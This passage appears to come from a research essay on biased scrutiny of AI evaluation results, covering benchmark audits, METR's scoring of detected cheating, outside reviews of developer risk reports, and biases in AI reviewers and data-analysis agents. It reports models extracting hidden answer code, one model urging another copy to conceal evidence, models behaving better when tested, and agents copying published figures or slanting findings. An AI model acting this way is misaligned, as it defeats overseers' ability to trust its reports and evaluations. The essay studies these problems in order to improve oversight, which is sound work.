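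The two studies can both be right, because Chen and colleagues' agents had a fixed score to improve, while the other study's agents had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer.

The two teams probably hoped for different results as well. Some of the second study's researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, so they may have welcomed the agents' failure. They disclose this and admit that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations. The graders also had reasons to be harsh, since they had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers.

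The team took several steps against its own bias. It gave the agents an extra 24 hours when their drafts fell short, repeated one of the tests with a different company's model and published the graders' reviews. It also asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, some of which were wrong. Most of those who answered expected the agents to get stuck in engineering errors, but the agents completed nearly all the engineering unaided. Most also expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the team found no significant cheating. Recording the predictions made it harder for the team to overlook better-than-expected results. A stronger test of the graders would have mixed the agents' papers with human ones and hidden who wrote them, though the graders might have guessed.

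The agents themselves seem to have preferred good news. They could send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

An AI reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but this doesn't show that it can judge research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

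### Auditing failures and auditing passes

OpenAI's audit of a programming benchmark has a similar gap. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and an AI system solves one if its change to the code passes hidden tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

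OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers looked at each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

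It was sensible to start the audit with the problems that o3 repeatedly failed, because repeated failure by a capable model is a reason to suspect the test. But an audit of failures can only find results that were too harsh on the model. Three experts reviewed each problem when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024. The problems that o3 failed have now had a second, much more thorough review than the problems it reliably passed.

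OpenAI did check some welcome results that looked too good. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it had memorized information from the software's release notes. Further probing found that all the models tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. An ordinary pass with a subtle mistake in the code would not have attracted the same attention.

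Other researchers have looked for such mistakes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined passing solutions from three leading systems almost a year before OpenAI published its audit. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems and applied them to solutions from 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the solutions that had passed. The top system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

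The same score can therefore rise or fall depending on which results people audit. The top system had passed 394 problems, and the stronger tests cut that to 311. If the system had failed all 82 of the problems OpenAI found faulty, and its rejected solutions to them were correct, counting those solutions would raise the total from 394 to 476.

| What the auditors check | Corrected score |
|---|---|
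| Nothing | 79% |
| Passes only | 62% |
| Failures only | Up to 95% |
| Both | Up to 79% |

The upper figures are extreme, since the system surely got some of those 82 problems wrong. Some of the stronger tests may also be too strict, which would make 62% too low. Still, an auditor who checked only one side could become confident in a figure that is far off, even if checking both sides would have barely changed her original estimate.

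A good audit of passing results also has to measure how often it rejects sound work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked software project maintainers whether they would accept AI-written solutions that had passed automated tests. The maintainers rejected many of them, but they also accepted only 68% of the original human-written solutions, so METR measured the AI systems against 68% instead of 100%. Without this comparison, the maintainers' ordinary strictness would have looked like a fault in the AI's work.

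A developer usually wants its model to pass capability tests, but it has a reason to want the model to fail tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks. If such a test rejected correct solutions, it would make a dangerous model look safe. If a developer checked its coding tests for this fault but seldom checked its hacking tests, that would be a sign of asymmetric scrutiny. A developer could compare the two kinds of audit using only its own records, but none seems to have published such a comparison.

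### How should cheating count?

Even a test with sound questions can produce very different results depending on how people score cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

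| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. A standard rule is useful because someone who chose a rule after seeing the results could pick the one that gave the figure they wanted. A developer that wants to show its model is below a danger threshold would prefer a low figure, while a developer that wants to advertise its model, or a critic who wants to warn about its dangers, would prefer a high one.

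No scoring rule solves the whole problem. A model that finds hidden answers has shown a skill that could be dangerous elsewhere, even though it has not shown that it can do the task. METR can also apply the rule only to cheating it detects, so a model that hides its cheating scores higher than one that cheats openly.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, mainly because of the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's judgement is reasonable, but it relied more on prior belief and OpenAI's data than on METR's new measurement.

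METR also found some reassurance in the model's visible misbehaviour. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model and told METR about incidents, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasons that a company able to catch and report such behaviour would probably also catch something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

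This is a good argument for checking clean results carefully. But people could also use it to read any result as reassuring, by treating misbehaviour as a sign of good monitoring and a clean record as proof of safety. METR avoids this by stating in advance that a clean record would not be conclusive, and says that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's systems to tell the two explanations apart.

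### Deadlines and a withdrawn update

Time pressure gives reviewers another reason to prefer "safe". In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests, in some cases from months to days. Shorter tests find fewer problems of every kind, but that alone doesn't make the review uneven. It would be uneven if a release went ahead unless somebody objected, because a "safe" finding would then need no further work, while someone would have to establish before the launch date that an "unsafe" one was real. Reports of shorter testing don't show whether reviewers treat the two kinds of finding this way.

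Developers do act on some unwelcome findings. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update a few days after releasing it because the update made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

That decision is good evidence that commercial wishes do not always win, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI checks welcome and unwelcome findings equally hard. On Kunda's account, people give up a conclusion they want when they can't justify it to a neutral observer, so asymmetric scrutiny should matter least for a serious and repeated failure, and more for a borderline result that somebody can plausibly blame on the grading. The public also hears mainly about the unwelcome findings that survive review. If a team reran a test until its model passed, outsiders might never learn of the earlier failures.

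### Outside review of developers' risk reports

Outsiders who don't share a developer's wishes may notice what its own staff pass over. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR (2025) reviewed the first, a pilot report on sabotage by AI models, while it was still a draft. METR asked for further evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. Lerner and Tetlock's work suggests that this was a good time for criticism, since Anthropic had not yet committed to a final version.

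In later reviews, METR usually accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised it was being tested, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment.

In May, METR (2026) was harsher about another report, finding that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research. The conclusion rested partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A "no" presumably meant that the model could not do the work, so the mistake favoured the welcome conclusion. This one mistake can't show that Anthropic checks welcome figures less carefully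 than unwelcome ones, since nobody knows how many mistakes in the other direction its staff had already corrected.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR thus judged the argument separately from whether its conclusion was true, which Edwards and Smith's students could not do. In both reviews, however, METR was confident partly because the model had been in public use without apparent disaster, and that evidence isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

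The terms of these reviews limit what they can prove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. OpenAI had a similar legal right over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

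A veto lets a developer see a review's conclusion before deciding whether to allow publication, which is the opposite of a registered report. METR's published critical reviews show that Anthropic does not block everything it dislikes, but readers can't tell from them whether a developer has blocked others. A developer could remove this doubt by agreeing, before the review starts, that it will be published, and keeping only the right to redact specified kinds of secrets.

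Payment is less of a concern because METR accepts none for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR still needs the companies' cooperation, which might make it reluctant to offend them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post about the August report, thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review but had not used it.

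METR has also begun making its own assessments instead of only reviewing what developers write. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning. METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

A later METR investigation of Anthropic came with more serious redactions. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's own contribution to research. METR's team had not expected such a large effect. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic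 had already crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this progress down, and METR said some of the redacted findings were among those that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Outside readers therefore can't check some of the most important evidence for the unwelcome conclusion.

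## Do AI reviewers favour welcome findings too?

AI systems often favour a finding when somebody tells them to look for it, but most of the evidence concerns agents that analyse data, not models that check findings. Evidence about checking matters because a developer whose agents produce more findings than its staff can read will probably use language models for the first review. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which found that reviewers already had AI help with at least 15.8% of reviews. Those reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers.

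### How could a model prefer an answer?

A model can learn to check findings unevenly from its training text, even if it has no wishes of its own. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that look successful minus the share that hold up. If 92% look successful and 36% replicate, the gap is 56 percentage points. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models trained on this literature inherit its bias. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with argument rather than measurement.

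A preference can also come from the instructions, for instance if they mention a launch date, or from training that rewards a model for pleasing people. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which human raters, and models trained on their ratings, often preferred an answer that agreed with a user's mistake to one that corrected it. It also describes a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi, in which models gave way more readily when a user objected in conversation than when the task looked like an evaluation. Older experiments may therefore overstate how sycophantic models would be in a formal review.

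Prior belief can bias a model even when nobody has told it which answer to prefer. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models facts that should have overturned an earlier conclusion. It found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, though one model that reasoned at length showed almost none on one type.

### The same paper with a different result

Mahoney's experiment would be easy to repeat with AI reviewers, but the closest study changed results for another purpose, to test whether the reviewers detect faulty reasoning. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to damage the logic of nearly 150 AI papers. In some copies, it weakened or negated a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion, for example by cutting a score from 0.907 to 0.807. In others, it overstated the conclusion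 or main finding. Automatic reviewing systems then reviewed the original and altered versions.

The changes had no significant effect on the reviews' scores, their tone or how much they discussed the soundness of the research. Dycke and Gurevych did not count how many reviews named the planted flaw, and they did not vary the reviewers' prior beliefs or what the reviewers were told to hope for. A reviewer that strongly favoured large improvements should have given lower scores when an improvement shrank, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence against such a preference. A reviewer that barely takes in a paper's results would also be expected to show no effect.

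Newer models can be just as bad at finding flaws. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two lightweight OpenAI models checked reports on computer-network tasks. They accepted all 6 sound reports and all 24 that contained a planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot of the network. A simple program written to look for those defects rejected all 24. A reviewer that misses every flaw treats welcome and unwelcome findings equally, so a developer should first make sure that its AI reviewer can find flaws.

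Wording affects the ratings AI reviewers give. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), AI reviewers compared two versions of the same papers, one worded more confidently than the other. They preferred the confident version 36% of the time and the tentative one 4% of the time, with average scores of 4.3 and 3.9 respectively. If a team writes up good news more confidently than bad news, even a reviewer with no preference about the result could rate the good news higher.

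A paper's subject may also affect how AI reviewers rate it. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers overrated papers written by language models and undervalued human-written papers about bias, risk and limitations. They might also undervalue a warning about a dangerous model, but the study compared different papers, which may have differed in quality too.

General leniency is a separate problem from favouring welcome findings. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model used phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. A reviewer that lenient would let through bad findings whether they were welcome or unwelcome.

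### When the reviewer knows the expected answer

In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The labels mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, not how well they distinguished vulnerable code from sound code. A "SAFE" label would therefore tend to make the models catch fewer flaws and wrongly flag sound code less often.

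This experiment measures flaw detection, but it varies prior belief rather than preference, because an earlier test gives information about the code. Most research on sycophancy has the same problem. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion can be valid evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing it may be updating rationally. To isolate the effect of a preference, an experimenter has to state it without giving evidence about what is true.

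Knowing the published answer can also stop an agent from noticing that something is missing. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce 221 results from 54 papers. Ten of the results were impossible to reproduce because data or code was missing. Given only the available materials, both agents recognised all ten in each of three runs. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code recognised 63.3% of these cases and Codex 90%. In the cases they missed, they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting the problem.

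The researchers then told the agents to try defensible alternatives and select whichever result came closest to the paper's. Claude Code recognised 70% of the impossible cases and Codex 60%. With access to the paper but without this instruction, they had recognised 63.3% and 90%, so the instruction seems to have hurt only Codex. Each figure is based on 30 attempts. The experiment measures how well agents detect flaws when a published number gives them an expected answer, but nobody told them that this answer was welcome.

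### Do models go easy on their own work?

Research from 2024 found that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to a preference for it. But a model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores with reference judgements of quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers from an equally capable model, because weak judges make mistakes on hard questions whoever wrote the answers.

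In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models judged the same action more leniently when the context implied it was their own. The difference was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions, which a safety monitor most needs to catch.

Labels can have the opposite effect. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) changed only a paper's statement about its use of AI. Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Argon penalised papers that disclosed an agent's work, while three other language models showed no significant penalty. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which concerns literary style, AI judges chose AI-written text about 50% of the time when they did not know who wrote it. They chose it about 40% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and just over 60% when it was falsely labelled as human-written.

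These results are compatible, because recognising work as one's own is different from reading that some AI produced it. Hiding authorship would guard against both biases, as long as the reviewer couldn't guess who or what produced the work. The experiments mostly measured ratings and choices rather than the errors reviewers named, and none separated a preference from a prior belief. A model may review its own code less strictly because of a prior belief that the code is right, rather than a preference for its own work.

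### Agents told to find a result

The clearest effects come from agents that analyse data. In a second study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave survey data to Claude Code and Codex and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
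|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The agent is a researcher who believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts changed far more than its estimates. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, but the verdicts were in almost complete agreement.

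Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing rules, but that can't be the whole explanation. When told to find support, Claude Code wrote down no rule for reaching its verdict in 12 of 20 plans, compared with 9 of 20 under the neutral prompt. Even among the runs that stated a rule, at least 6 of 8 must have ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt. Someone other than the agent should therefore set the rule and apply it.

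The study does not perfectly separate a belief from an instruction to find support, because the researcher in the second prompt also favoured tougher immigration laws. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu made a cleaner comparison in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Telling the models that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to their verdicts. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between models told it was implausible and models encouraged to look for support.

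An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each analysis. It rejected 21% to 23% of those done without pressure and more than half of those aimed at confirmation. The audit is useful, but the analyses it approved still showed the push towards support. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts. Under neutral instructions, it rejected 5% of its own analyses and 19% to 29% of the other models', which may be because its own were better.

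The problem persists in newer models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, compared with about 5% expected from a valid test chosen in advance. The study measures what agents report, and its request made any striking result welcome, whatever its direction.

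Telling an agent to look for supporting evidence is much more explicit pressure than mentioning a launch date. These experiments show that agents can produce slanted findings, but they don't show that a reviewing model would check an unwelcome finding more closely than a welcome one.

### An experiment with safety findings

No published study seems to have reversed the result of a safety finding and had AI reviewers judge both versions. A researcher could adapt the planted-flaw test described earlier by writing "safe" and "unsafe" versions of 200 evaluation reports, each with and without an error that damages both conclusions equally.

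Each reviewer would read in its instructions that the developer hopes to release the model, that the developer hopes to demonstrate a danger, or nothing about the developer's hopes. It would also read that earlier tests had mostly found the model safe or mostly found it unsafe. Running every combination in a fresh session would take 200 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 4,800 reviews.

Reviewers can reasonably doubt a surprising result because of earlier tests, but not because the developer hoped for a different one. If reviewers caught more errors in "unsafe" reports when the developer hoped for a release, and fewer when it hoped to find a danger, the developer's stated preference would be causing the difference. If they were harder on "unsafe" reports regardless of the instructions, that bias probably came from training.

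### What can a developer do with an AI reviewer?

A model can review a finding in a new session with no memory of having reviewed the opposite result, which a person can't do. A developer could therefore have a model review every finding twice, once as written and once with the result reversed, and count any objection to the methods against both versions. This resembles requiring approval from two reviewers with opposite wishes. In the earlier illustration, that rule removed the tilt but rejected nearly twice as many sound findings, so someone would have to check the model's objections.

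Removing the results is even easier. One reason to try it is that some agents stopped noticing missing data once they could read the paper.

Developers can also replay the agent that produced a finding. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it on subsamples of the data and see whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis looks favourable. Let λ be how often it chooses the analysis on favourable subsamples, divided by how often it chooses it overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is roughly

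λ × reported p-value

so a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 if λ is 2. In simulations, this brought the rate of false positives close to 5%. The method needs many runs, and it can't correct for a person who keeps rewording the request.

### Many copies with one bias

Using more AI reviewers adds little if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

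k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is that correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and however many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from their own provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. Using models from several companies may not help much, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

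Copies of an AI reviewer would all favour "safe" findings if they received the same instructions mentioning a release date and each leaned that way in response. Correlated errors alone don't create this bias. People who want different answers can offset each other's biases, but adding more copies with the same prompt wouldn't offset a bias they all share.

One advantage of a shared bias is that a developer can measure it once and correct for it in every copy. The developer would have to repeat the measurement for each new model and prompt, since the instruction that transformed Claude Code's verdicts barely affected Codex's. A developer could also tell half the copies that it hopes for a "safe" result and the other half that it hopes for an "unsafe" one. That might balance the effect of the instructions, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the copies had learned in training.
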